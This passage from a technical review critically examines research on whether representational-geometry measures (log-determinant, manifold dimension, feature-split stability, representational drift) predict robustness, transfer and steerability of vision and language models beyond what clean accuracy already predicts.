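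Tiny-ImageNet-C looks like a better test, because the best checkpoint came early. The correlations there were −0.774 for the log-determinant, +0.847 for curvature and −0.832 for GeoScore, with p-values consistent with 20 checkpoints. But the checkpoints selected in the two halves of the table cannot both be right. According to the paper, both tests used the same checkpoints, and all the measures came from clean CIFAR-10 embeddings. The checkpoint with the lowest log-determinant should therefore be the same for both shifted datasets, yet it is epoch 199 for one and epoch 20 for the other. GeoScore has the same problem, with epochs 160 and 60. The paper also doesn't explain how a classifier with ten outputs was scored on a dataset with different categories. The three selected checkpoints all came within 0.6 points of the best, but this is weak evidence that the measures select well, because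 the paper gives no figure for a checkpoint chosen at random.

The paper's other claims of generality have weaker support. It refers to a replication on ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, in its appendix, but the appendix gives no numbers for it. The paper also reports the measures for different layers and neighbourhood sizes, but not their correlations with accuracy, so it doesn't show that the relationship holds across these choices. Mean curvature changes sign with the neighbourhood size k, from +0.04 at k = 5 to −0.11 at k = 10, so the sign of a curvature value is meaningless on its own. Geometry followed accuracy closely for some classes and weakly for others.

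To show that TorRicc predicts robustness, an experiment would need to compare fully trained networks with similar clean accuracy, or at least control for clean accuracy among the checkpoints.

### Feature-split stability and corrupted images

Raju ran a test with such a control, for a different measure. He asked whether models with higher feature-split stability on clean images show a smaller drop in LogME when the images are corrupted. He tested his 170 pretrained vision models on all 19 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, at the highest severity.

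A model with a high clean LogME can drop further, which could create a spurious correlation between stability and the drop. Raju therefore calculated the partial Spearman correlation between the two, controlling for clean LogME. If stability protected a representation, more stable models would have smaller drops and the correlation would be negative.

| Dataset | Partial correlation with the loss of LogME | 95% confidence interval |
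|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | +0.26 | +0.08 to +0.43 |
| CIFAR-100-C | −0.03 | −0.20 to +0.27 |

Neither result supports a protective effect. On CIFAR-10, the more stable models lost slightly more accuracy. Raju concludes that there is no consistent association, because the effect is small and did not recur on CIFAR-100. This caution is sensible because many of the 170 models, which come from 36 families, are closely related. They carry less information than 170 independent models would, so an interval that treats them as independent is probably too narrow. The CIFAR-100 interval also includes a weak protective effect of up to −0.20.

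The result fits the rotation argument that feature-split stability need not be related to how a network responds to fog. Training could still have tended to link the two, but apparently it did not across these models.

Neither this null result nor the correlation of −0.88 for the log-determinant refutes the other, because the two studies differ in too many ways.

| | Log-determinant and curvature | Feature-split stability |
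|---|---|---|
| What the measure depends on | Distances between neighbours within each class | How information is spread over the coordinates |
| Effect of rotating the coordinates | None | Can change the score completely |
| Labels for the clean images | Needed | Not needed |
| Networks | Checkpoints of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 | 170 finished models from a public library |
| Outcome | Accuracy on shifted images | Loss of LogME on corrupted images |
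| Control for clean performance | None | Clean LogME |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C depends on a classifier that learned its boundaries from clean images, whereas LogME estimates how well a readout fitted to the corrupted images and their labels would do. A model can therefore lose a lot of accuracy but little LogME, for example when a shift moves all the embeddings across the old boundaries together. LogME is also not a percentage, so a drop of 0.1 doesn't correspond to a fixed number of misclassified images.

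The networks also differ in their training data. Few of the public models were trained on CIFAR, so even the clean CIFAR images, enlarged to fit each model, differ noticeably from the images they learned from. The checkpoints, by contrast, were tested on altered versions of the kind of image they were trained on.

Both findings could be true. Within one training run, class graphs may become simpler as OOD accuracy rises, while among finished models the spread of information over coordinates is unrelated to robustness to corruption. Evidence for the first measure therefore doesn't support the second. To compare them, someone would have to compute both on the same finished models and relate each to accuracy on the same shifted images, controlling for clean accuracy.

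### Class manifolds and new categories

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this design. It compares looking for warning signs in a network to measuring cholesterol, which doctors could act on before they understood how it contributes to heart disease. Each marker is a single number computed from clean data, without any information about the later task.

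They treat the embeddings of all the images in one class as a cloud, which they call an object manifold. To measure how easily a linear classifier can separate two clouds, they consider random projections onto fewer and fewer dimensions. The critical number N_crit is the smallest number of dimensions at which the clouds are still separable at least half of the time. It breaks down into three properties of the clouds:

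N_crit = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + R⁻²))

where P is the number of classes. D, the effective dimension, reflects how many directions of variation within the classes matter for separating them. R, the effective radius, is the spread of a class relative to the position of its centre. Ψ, the effective utility, lies between 0 and 1 and is low when a network has compressed its classes without making them correspondingly easier to separate. All three give more weight to the points that determine where a separating boundary can go, much as a support vector machine relies on the points nearest its boundary.

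With two classes, D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N_crit is 20/(0.9 × 2), or about 11. Reducing D to 8 lowers N_crit to about 9. A lower effective dimension thus makes the existing classes easier to separate, but Chou and colleagues found that it predicts worse performance on new classes.

They trained several architectures on CIFAR-10, including ResNets, VGG networks, a MobileNet, an EfficientNet and a DenseNet. For each pairing of an architecture with one of two optimizers, they trained 48 networks, covering every combination of four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three seeds. All the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly and classified between 88% and 95% of the clean test images correctly. The researchers then froze each network and trained a linear probe on the categories of CIFAR-100 or on a shrunken version of ImageNet. The outcome was the probe's accuracy.

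Higher effective dimension and utility on CIFAR-10 were associated with better probe performance on the new categories, across all architectures and both optimizers. The participation ratio, averaged over classes, also predicted this performance well. Clean accuracy and simple statistics such as the proportion of active units correlated weakly and inconsistently with it. The embeddings of the training images already contained the predictive signal.

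A plausible reason is that a network trained to tell cats from trucks doesn't need the information that distinguishes one cat from another. Discarding it makes the class compact, but leaves little information for a probe that has to separate breeds of cat. Chou and colleagues call this overspecialization and present it as a hypothesis that still lacks a theoretical basis.

The design avoids the main weakness of the TorRicc experiment because all the networks had finished training. But clean accuracy varied over only seven points, and a predictor with a restricted range tends to correlate weakly with anything. The learning rate and weight decay may also determine both the compression of the classes and the quality of the probes. Dimension could still predict accuracy in that case, but forcing a network to keep more dimensions might not improve it. Untrained networks also have very high-dimensional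 classes and generalize badly, so high dimension is a good sign only among trained networks with comparable clean accuracy.

The link between compression and poor performance did not hold for corrupted images. When Chou and colleagues tested the same kind of network on CIFAR-10-C, using the network's own classifier, clean test accuracy was the best predictor of accuracy on the corrupted images, although it did not always work. The geometric pattern varied across the six corruption types they show, which include noise, fog and JPEG compression.

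This makes a shared trend in accuracy a more likely explanation of the TorRicc correlations, because the training data and corrupted test set are the same as in TorRicc and clean accuracy is among the predictors. It does not settle the question, because the markers did not include the log-determinant or curvature of neighbour graphs.

An earlier study from the same group, *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025), found a similar split between the two kinds of shift. The networks whose features changed most during training did badly on CIFAR-100 classes, but their accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C did not reflect this. In these networks, the feature clouds of the new classes had larger radii, and variation within classes lined up more closely with the directions of the class centres, making it harder to distinguish from differences between classes.

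Feature-split stability cannot substitute for these markers. Across Raju's 170 models, its correlation with the participation ratio averaged −0.36 over six datasets. He computed the ratio over whole datasets instead of class by class, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they provide no evidence that the two approaches would favour the same models.

### A test on public models

Chou and colleagues then tested their rule on models they had not trained. The PyTorch library offers two sets of ImageNet weights for many architectures. The newer set, v2, comes from an updated training recipe and has higher ImageNet accuracy. For 20 architectures, they measured the effective dimension and utility of both versions on ImageNet. They predicted that the version with the higher values would transfer better, and made no prediction unless both differences exceeded the combined standard errors.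 They checked the predictions with linear probes on nine other datasets, including images of flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

For example, in one of the smaller RegNets, a family of convolutional networks, the v2 weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7% but lowered effective dimension from 11.35 to 9.19 and utility from 0.935 to 0.908. A probe for recognising aircraft models was right 40.4% of the time with the v1 weights and 23.0% with v2.

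The rule produced predictions for 14 architectures, and 92 of the 126 predictions (73%) were correct. The paper compares this with 37% for choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy. The 37% figure is consistent with a count over all 180 combinations of architecture and dataset, including those for which the geometric rule produced no prediction. The published probe accuracies can be used to compare the two methods on the same 126 cases.

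| Architectures | Predictions | Geometric rule correct | Higher ImageNet accuracy correct | Always v1 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten convolutional networks | 90 | 72 | 18 | 72 |
| Three vision transformers | 27 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 126 | 92 (73%) | 40 (32%) | 85 (67%) |

Choosing by ImageNet accuracy does even worse on this subset than the paper reports, so the mismatch did not make the geometric rule look better. The last column is more troubling because the rule favoured v1 for 13 of the 14 architectures, so it differs from always choosing v1 only for the Wide ResNet. Eight of those 13 are RegNets, and the v2 weights share many training changes, such as stronger data augmentation. The 126 predictions are therefore much closer to one observation about the newer training recipes than to 126 separate successes.

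The rule deserves credit for the direction of its predictions. Before the results on the nine datasets were known, nobody had a reason to choose the less accurate weights, but the rule from the CIFAR-10 experiments favored them. It also predicted the one exception correctly. For the vision transformers, it did no better than chance. Their two versions also differ in how they were trained on ImageNet. In v1, the pretrained features were kept fixed and only a linear classifier was trained, while in v2 the whole network was adapted.

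Other markers and pairs of markers, including the participation ratio and a measure of how tightly each class has collapsed around its average, gave correct predictions 62% to 76% of the time. Some did slightly better than the chosen pair, effective dimension and utility. The finding is best understood as a general one about how much variation a network keeps within its classes.

All of these probes left the network frozen. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on flowers or cars, v1 and v2 reached similar accuracy, though v1 sometimes learned faster at first. So an unpromising geometry in the pretrained network did not lower final accuracy much once training could change it.

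## Changes of geometry after fine-tuning, and steering

Fine-tuning a whole network changes the geometry of its representations as well as its answers. Language-model developers routinely do this to a base model, which has only learned to continue text, so that it follows instructions. To measure the drift, we give the base and fine-tuned models the same inputs and compare their representations.

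### Drift in 23 pairs of language models

Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, compared 23 pairs of models with 0.14 to 7 billion parameters, from 11 families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral. He gave each pair four sets of 50 short prompts: scientific facts, descriptions of scenes, requests for explanations, and small talk. For each prompt, he averaged the final layer's activations over the tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads) and rescaled the result to length 1. Fifty prompts give 1,225 pairwise distances, and the drift score is

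drift = 1 − ρ(D(X_base), D(X_tuned))

where ρ is Spearman correlation and D lists the cosine distances computed from all the coordinates. A drift of 0 means that both models put the pairs of prompts in the same order of distance. He also computed 1 minus debiased CKA and 1 minus a similarity score based on Procrustes alignment.

| Pair | RDM drift | CKA drift | Procrustes drift |
|---|---|---|---|
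| Average of all 23 | 25.1% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.9% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.1% | 6.3% | 13.8% |
| BLOOM-560M | 35.5% | 31.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 10.9% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 13.0% | 5.0% | 22.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 10.6% | 3.5% | 2.6% |

The Pythia pair doesn't belong in the comparison because its second model was trained separately on a deduplicated copy of the same data, rather than instruction-tuned from the first. Oddly, the RDM drift between these two models is smaller than the drift between all but one of the tuned models and their bases.

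The Procrustes figures also look suspicious. Procrustes drift is lower than CKA drift in all 11 pairs with up to 1.1 billion parameters and higher in all 12 larger pairs. The two Llama pairs have nearly the same drift on the other scores, but their Procrustes drift differs by a factor of three. A change in the calculation partway through the experiment seems a more likely cause than a change in how models behave above a certain size.

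Some of the measured drift may come from how the prompts were formatted. If a model had a chat template, which is fixed text that marks who is speaking, Raju wrapped each prompt in it. Base models often have none, so the two models in a pair could receive different text. With a five-word prompt, the template may supply most of the tokens averaged into the embedding. The template adds nearly the same vector to every embedding, which changes the cosine distances, but the centering step in CKA largely removes that vector. Running each tuned model with and without its template would show how large the effect is.

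### Whether the RDM score is twice as sensitive

Raju concludes that Shesha detects nearly twice as much geometric change as CKA. But the drift score compares the full RDMs of two models, as representational similarity analysis does. It doesn't split the coordinates, so it measures similarity rather than feature-split stability.

Raju attributes the higher drift figure to CKA's insensitivity to rotation. That cannot be the reason, because rotation does not change a full cosine RDM either, as Raju notes in the revised *Geometric Stability* paper.

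The claim of double sensitivity also assumes that 1 minus a rank correlation and 1 minus CKA share a scale, which they don't. Mehrer and colleagues squared the correlation between RDMs when they compared retrained networks. Squaring CKA in the same way adds no information about the models, but it raises the drift from 12.9% to 24% (1 − 0.871²), almost the same as the RDM figure.

For a fairer comparison, we can use Raju's own noise experiment, in which he added random noise of increasing strength σ to 16 language models and computed the same scores. RDM drift was 1.5 to 1.7 times CKA drift at every noise level, so a ratio well above 1 is normal even for noise. Interpolating between his noise levels gives a σ of about 0.16 for an RDM drift of 25.1% and about 0.14 for a CKA drift of 12.9%. The gap between the measures is therefore about 15% in terms of σ, compared with about 100% in the raw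 drift percentages.

The gap remains for the Llama models. Their average RDM drift of 34.0% corresponds to a σ of about 0.19, but their CKA drift of 6.5% corresponds to only 0.09. Instruction tuning may have shifted all the embeddings together, or rearranged the smaller distances among the prompts, which CKA gives little weight. The paper's most striking figure, a ratio of 5.23, comes from only these two models.

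The ratio also varied with the type of prompt, from 1.44 for requests to 2.37 for facts. Raju suggests that instruction tuning reorganizes the geometry more broadly for prompts that are not instructions. But a ratio between two drift scores does not show which prompts drifted most.

### Drift as an early warning

To test whether drift correlates with loss of accuracy, Raju added noise at 51 levels to 26 sentence-embedding models. At each level he trained a linear probe on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative. The correlation with loss of accuracy was 0.927 for RDM drift, 0.937 for CKA and 0.935 for Procrustes. In a second test, on 15 language models, the correlations were 0.915, 0.912 and 0.903, respectively.

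These correlations are high mostly because of the experiment's design. More noise raises every drift score and makes the probe less accurate, so drift and accuracy both depend on a third quantity, as they do across the checkpoints of a single training run. The amount of noise would probably predict the loss of accuracy just as well as drift does. After instruction tuning, by contrast, drift may come with better answers.

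Raju then set an alarm at 5% drift for every measure. The RDM alarm went off at a lower noise level than the CKA alarm in 19 of the 26 embedding models and at the same level in the other seven. But the measures have different scales, so a shared threshold favours whichever gives larger values. At a σ of 0.10, the average RDM drift was 5.4% and the average CKA drift was 3.9%, so a CKA threshold slightly below 4% would have removed most of the RDM alarm's lead. The lead was small anyway, with the RDM alarm going off at an average σ of 0.123 and the CKA alarm at 0.136. Average accuracy had fallen by about 0.9 percentage points at the first level and 1.1 at the second.

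Procrustes gave the earliest alarm, at a σ of 0.040, but Raju rejects it because it raised too many false alarms, which he defined as alarms raised when accuracy had fallen by less than 1%. This test used LoRA-style changes. LoRA normally fine-tunes a model by adding a low-rank matrix to its weights. The paper describes the matrices by their rank and initial scale, which suggests that they were random rather than trained.

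The paper's text gives a false-alarm rate of 44% for Procrustes and 7.3% for both CKA and the RDM score. A figure caption gives 38.7% for Procrustes and 6.5% for the RDM score, based on 124 observations. The paper does not explain the difference. In both sets of figures, Procrustes has about six times as many false alarms as the RDM score, but the RDM score does no better than CKA. As with the early warnings, a higher threshold for Procrustes would reduce its false alarms.

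The area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a damaged model gets a higher score than an undamaged one, allows a comparison that doesn't depend on the scale. It was 0.990 for RDM drift, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA, effectively a tie. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the RDM score detected 90.2% of the damaged cases and Procrustes 85.4%. That gap may be only two cases, since the percentages would fit 37 and 35 out of 41.

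All three measures thus detect this kind of damage about equally well, and there is little reason to prefer one if each has a suitable threshold. The right threshold for instruction tuning is not yet known, because Raju does not report the accuracy of the 23 pairs.

### How fine-tuning can damage good features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) measures how much the features of image classifiers move and the resulting accuracy. It begins with a mathematical model in which the network computes features Bx from an input x, and a linear head v turns them into an answer, v·Bx. Linear probing trains only v, while fine-tuning trains v and B together, usually starting from a random v.

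A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, the right answer is always 2x₁ + 2x₂, and the pretrained network computes the single feature x₁ + x₂. A head that doubles this feature is right on every input, but the training inputs all have x₂ = 0.

Linear probing sets the head to 2 and gets every input right, including those with a nonzero x₂. Suppose fine-tuning instead starts with a head of 0. It raises the head v and the feature's weight b on x₁ at the same time. The weight on x₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is 0 in every training input. With very small steps, v² − b² keeps its starting value of −1, and training stops when v·b = 2, at v ≈ 1.25 and b ≈ 1.60. For an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the right answer is 2, but the fine-tuned network outputs about 1.25.

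In the general case, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX

where X contains the training inputs as rows and Y contains their answers. Each row of this gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs, so fine-tuning leaves the features unchanged in any direction perpendicular to all of them. The head, meanwhile, adapts to the features that did change. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the data, fine-tuning perfect features from a random head gives a positive OOD error throughout training, while linear probing ends with none. Stopping early is therefore no cure. In the example, the head rises from 0 to 1.25 without ever reaching 2.

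The example also shows how a drift score computed only on familiar prompts could miss a change that matters for unfamiliar ones. If we compare the representations only on inputs like those in training, every Euclidean distance has grown by the same factor of 1.6, so the rank correlation and CKA are exactly 1. The distortion appears only when the comparison includes inputs with a nonzero x₂.

As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues propose LP-FT, which first trains the head by linear probing and then fine-tunes the whole network. In the example, the head would start at 2, so the training error would already be zero and fine-tuning would change nothing. They tested LP-FT on ten distribution shifts, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs and paintings, or training on satellite images of North America and testing on images of Africa and Europe.

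| Method | Average accuracy, same distribution | Average accuracy, shifted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, are the two whose test images most resemble the training data. Linear probing's advantage across all ten averaged 6.9 points, but it was between 18 and 24 points on three shifts and averaged only 1.2 on the other seven. The largest gap was on DomainNet, the collection with the sketches, where fine-tuning was also worse on new sketches (84.5% against 89.4%), which distortion of unfamiliar inputs alone does not explain.

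To check the mechanism, Kumar and colleagues measured how far each image's features moved during training on Living-17, a set of animal categories in which the OOD images show different species from the training images. Fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by 0.0188 on average and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The theory predicts that OOD features move less, and they did, but they still moved 89% as far. In the linear model, features perpendicular to the training data do not move at all. LP-FT moved both groups less than a tenth as far as fine-tuning did, and raised OOD accuracy from 77.8% to 82.6%. LP-FT may therefore work more because it keeps features close to where they started than because it changes in-distribution and OOD features evenly.

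Keeping changes to the features small helps only if the pretrained features are good. With a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning scored 71% on the unfamiliar species, compared with 66% for linear probing. Fine-tuning also outperformed linear probing on CIFAR-10.1, where the shift is slight, by 92.3% to 82.7%, though LP-FT reached 93.5%.

Later evidence is mixed. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven ways of adapting a network across six training domains and found the opposite ranking. Linear probing had the lowest OOD accuracy, at 61%, and full fine-tuning had the highest, at 73%. It included clip art and real images from DomainNet, the collection on which linear probing had shown its largest advantage. The results are consistent with the theorem, which requires good features and a large shift. But they make the theorem hard to use, because an engineer seldom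 knows in advance whether the features are good enough.

Robustness also depends on how the model is fine-tuned. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on images with captions, to 81.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 48.1% on four shifted test sets. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports 81.3% on ImageNet and an average of 59.1% on four shifted test sets for ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. If the test sets are the same, a better fine-tuning recipe closed the gap to the earlier linear probe, which averaged 58.1%. The newer recipe may have started from a better classification head. Kumar and colleagues had suggested building CLIP's initial head from the category names, which would serve the same purpose as linear probing first.

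Other work builds on the distortion argument but does not settle it. *FRAMES-VQA* (2025), a benchmark for answering questions about images, includes as baselines LP-FT and WiSE-FT, which blends the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned networks. *FACT* (2026) cites the argument as a reason to prefer linear probing when labelled examples are few, but concedes that the linear analysis is a simplification.

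### Measures that use class labels

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, while steering adds a vector to its activations as it runs to try to change its behaviour, for example to make its text more positive. Raju argues in *The Geometric Canary* that geometric stability predicts which models will respond to steering. He introduces four measures that use class labels and groups them under the name Shesha.

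The table applies three of them to the cat, dog and truck from the opening section, with the cat and dog labelled as animals and the truck as a vehicle. It omits the fourth, which needs more inputs.

| Measure | How to compute it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Label alignment | Spearman correlation between the RDM and a table with 0 for pairs in the same class and 1 for other pairs | 0.87 |
| Variance ratio | Share of the total variance that lies between the class averages | 0.81 |
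| Class separation ratio | Mean distance between classes divided by mean distance within them | 3.5 |
| Discriminant stability | Average absolute cosine between the direction that best separates the classes in all the data and the same direction in random subsamples | – |

Only discriminant stability measures whether something survives a change, in this case the loss of some inputs. Label alignment measures how well the classes separate by comparing one RDM with a fixed table of labels. Nothing varies in that comparison, so label alignment isn't a stability measure by the definition used here. A representation can separate its classes well whether or not its geometry would survive the loss of half the coordinates. Raju reports no steering results for discriminant stability.

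### The steering experiments

Raju tested 69 sentence-embedding models on 1,000 sentences built from templates, and 35 of them also on SST-2 and MNLI. In MNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. He computed the geometric measures and did the steering on separate sets of sentences, which is good practice.

1. Train a linear probe on half of the steering sentences.
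2. Take the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, as the steering direction ŵ. With the three classes of MNLI, use the main direction along which the probe's weights distinguish them.
3. Replace each remaining embedding e with e + αŵ, for values of α from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5.
4. Record the largest drop in the probe's accuracy over all values of α.

He repeated this with 15 seeds, averaged the results for each model, and correlated the drop with each measure across models. The measures included two standard ones for class separation. The Fisher discriminant compares the distance between class averages with the spread within classes, and the silhouette score compares each input's distance to its own class with its distance to the nearest other class.

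| Measure | Artificial sentences | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label alignment | 0.894 | 0.962 | 0.974 |
| Fisher discriminant | 0.888 | 0.885 | 0.952 |
| Silhouette score | 0.889 | 0.884 | 0.650 |
| Procrustes alignment | 0.797 | 0.976 | 0.886 |
| Feature-split stability | 0.767 | 0.103 | 0.221 |

Label alignment correlates strongly with the accuracy drop in all three tests, though Procrustes alignment correlates slightly more strongly on SST-2. Feature-split stability correlates well only on the artificial sentences, and its partial correlation there falls to 0.053 after controlling for the Fisher discriminant and the silhouette score. The paper's text gives the MNLI correlation for feature-split stability as 0.35 instead of 0.221, but describes it as not significant either way.

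After the same controls, label alignment still has partial correlations of 0.62 to 0.76. Raju takes this as evidence that the reliability of the class structure matters in addition to its separation. A simpler reading is that label alignment captures aspects of separation that the other two measures miss. Label alignment cannot distinguish a reliable class structure from a fragile one, because it involves no perturbation.

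The drop in probe accuracy is a doubtful measure of control. Adding αŵ changes the probe's score by the same amount for every sentence, so once α is large enough, the probe gives every sentence the same label. With two equally common classes, its accuracy then falls to 50%. A probe that starts at 90% loses 40 points and one that starts at 75% loses 25, so the first model looks more steerable only because its probe was more accurate to begin with.

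Raju's control with random directions suggests that this happened on SST-2. In a space of 768 coordinates, a typical size for these models, a random unit vector has about 1/28 of its length along ŵ, so a random shift of 2 moves an embedding by about 0.07 along the probe's direction. Yet random shifts reduced accuracy by more than a third as much as shifts along ŵ did. If such small movements take many sentences across the boundary, a movement of 2 probably takes nearly all of them across. The recorded drop would then be close to the probe's original accuracy minus 50 points, which any good measure of class separation should predict. On MNLI, shifts along the steering direction reduced accuracy only 1.3 times as much as random ones, so much of the effect there was not specific to that direction.

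In the drift experiments, Raju treats a loss of accuracy as a sign of damage, but here he treats it as successful control. A convincing test would have a language model write text and check whether steering changed the sentiment as intended while the text stayed fluent and on topic. Raju acknowledges that he tested embedding models, not models generating text.

An early version of *Geometric Stability* included drift and steering results like these. In the revised version, Raju reports no steering experiments and says no claim about steering follows from his results.

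## What stability adds once accuracy is known

In the steering experiments, the best measures may only have identified the models whose probes were already the most accurate. Across the checkpoints of one training run, the log-determinant may only have tracked training progress. Anyone with labelled data can measure accuracy directly, so a stability measure is worth computing only if it provides information that accuracy doesn't. It can do this when networks with the same accuracy differ in a way that matters.

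### Same accuracy, different behaviour

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the MNLI sentence pairs, changing only the initial weights of the classifier and the order of the training examples. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI examples. Two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of these examples on average, and on 72% of them the copies were either all correct or all wrong.

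McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts such as word overlap. On pairs that swap the subject and object, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. But the copies performed fairly consistently in five of the six main categories of HANS.

The copies also differ internally. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites evidence that copies that cope with misleading word overlap and copies that fail lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. Two copies are in the same basin if we can move from one set of weights to the other without the loss rising much. The basins divide the copies into groups, but they don't show which group copes with the overlap. Ding and colleagues had the same difficulty when they needed OOD labels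 to choose a reference model.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a flaw in the data that biases every model in the same way. For example, a skin lesion classifier relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Retrained copies would probably all learn to use the ink, so comparing their geometries would not expose the problem. Comparing geometries could help expose underspecification, because the copies then fail in different ways.

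The table covers 50 copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet from different seeds, and 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on far more images. It gives the mean accuracy of the copies, with the standard deviation in percentage points in brackets. The corruptions are at the highest severity. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
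|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

With 50,000 test images, chance alone would produce a spread of only about 0.2 points on the pixelated images, so the ResNets do differ there. Clean accuracy was a poor predictor of which copies would do better. Its correlation with accuracy on each corruption was weak, and every confidence interval included zero. On ObjectNet the rank correlation was 0.22 for the ResNets and 0.47 for BiT.

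D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of them assigned similarly reliable probabilities to images from the four familiar cameras, but their reliability differed clearly on the fifth. However, there were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test set.

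A small test set can create apparent differences between copies of a network. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned the base version of BERT 1,000 times on MRPC, in which a model judges whether two sentences are paraphrases. The copies' test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but their accuracy over the whole distribution had an estimated standard deviation of only 0.21, so about 93% of the variance in test accuracy was noise from the test set. Even a measure that tracked the copies' true accuracy perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.26 (0.21/0.80) with their test scores. For the large version of BERT, whose copies did differ, the corresponding limit is 0.93. A weak correlation may therefore mean that the networks hardly differed in accuracy rather than that the measure is bad.

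### The same output from different networks

Two networks can also differ internally while agreeing on every possible input. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied tiny networks that each draw a single picture. (This is not the Kumar who studied fine-tuning.) Each network takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre and returns its colour, so running the network on every pixel produces the picture. We can also colour each pixel by one hidden neuron's activation, which gives a complete map of what that neuron does.

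One of these networks outputs a picture of a skull. Visitors to the website Picbreeder evolved the network over many generations by repeatedly choosing among 15 pictures. Kumar and colleagues kept its architecture, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to produce the same skull. The two networks produce pictures that look identical. In the evolved network, the neuron maps become symmetric in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the maps are an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers.

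They then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight almost always distorted the picture and broke its symmetry.

The trained network's neurons might look disordered only because we are viewing them in the wrong coordinates, a concern that also applies to feature-split stability. Kumar and colleagues therefore also examined principal components and changed the weights in random directions, and the difference between the networks remained.

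These networks show that behaviour does not determine internal structure. Both give the same colour at every pixel, so neither can be more accurate than the other, whichever pixels are tested. Their outputs can differ only when the weights change. Kumar and colleagues argue that the difference in structure will affect learning, creativity and generalization in large models, but theirs is a position paper based on networks that draw one picture each. The comparison also favours the evolved network, because Picbreeder produced new pictures partly by altering weights and visitors kept the ones they liked. Networks that responded well to altered weights therefore had more descendants.

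### How much accuracy already predicts

Among networks that vary widely in accuracy, it is hard to find a better predictor of accuracy on shifted data than clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on familiar data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern deep networks, and plotted each model's clean accuracy against its shifted accuracy. They plotted both on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy to the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. On this scale, the models often fell close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variance in shifted accuracy that the line explains.

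| Training data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with changed brightness | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained networks | New camera locations | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 |

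Changing the architecture, training set size or training length mostly moved models along the line. When Miller and colleagues tested networks after every epoch, clean accuracy still explained 99% of the variance in accuracy on CIFAR-10.2. This strengthens the case against the correlations Hazratian and Zia found across checkpoints, since CIFAR-10.2 was one of their test sets.

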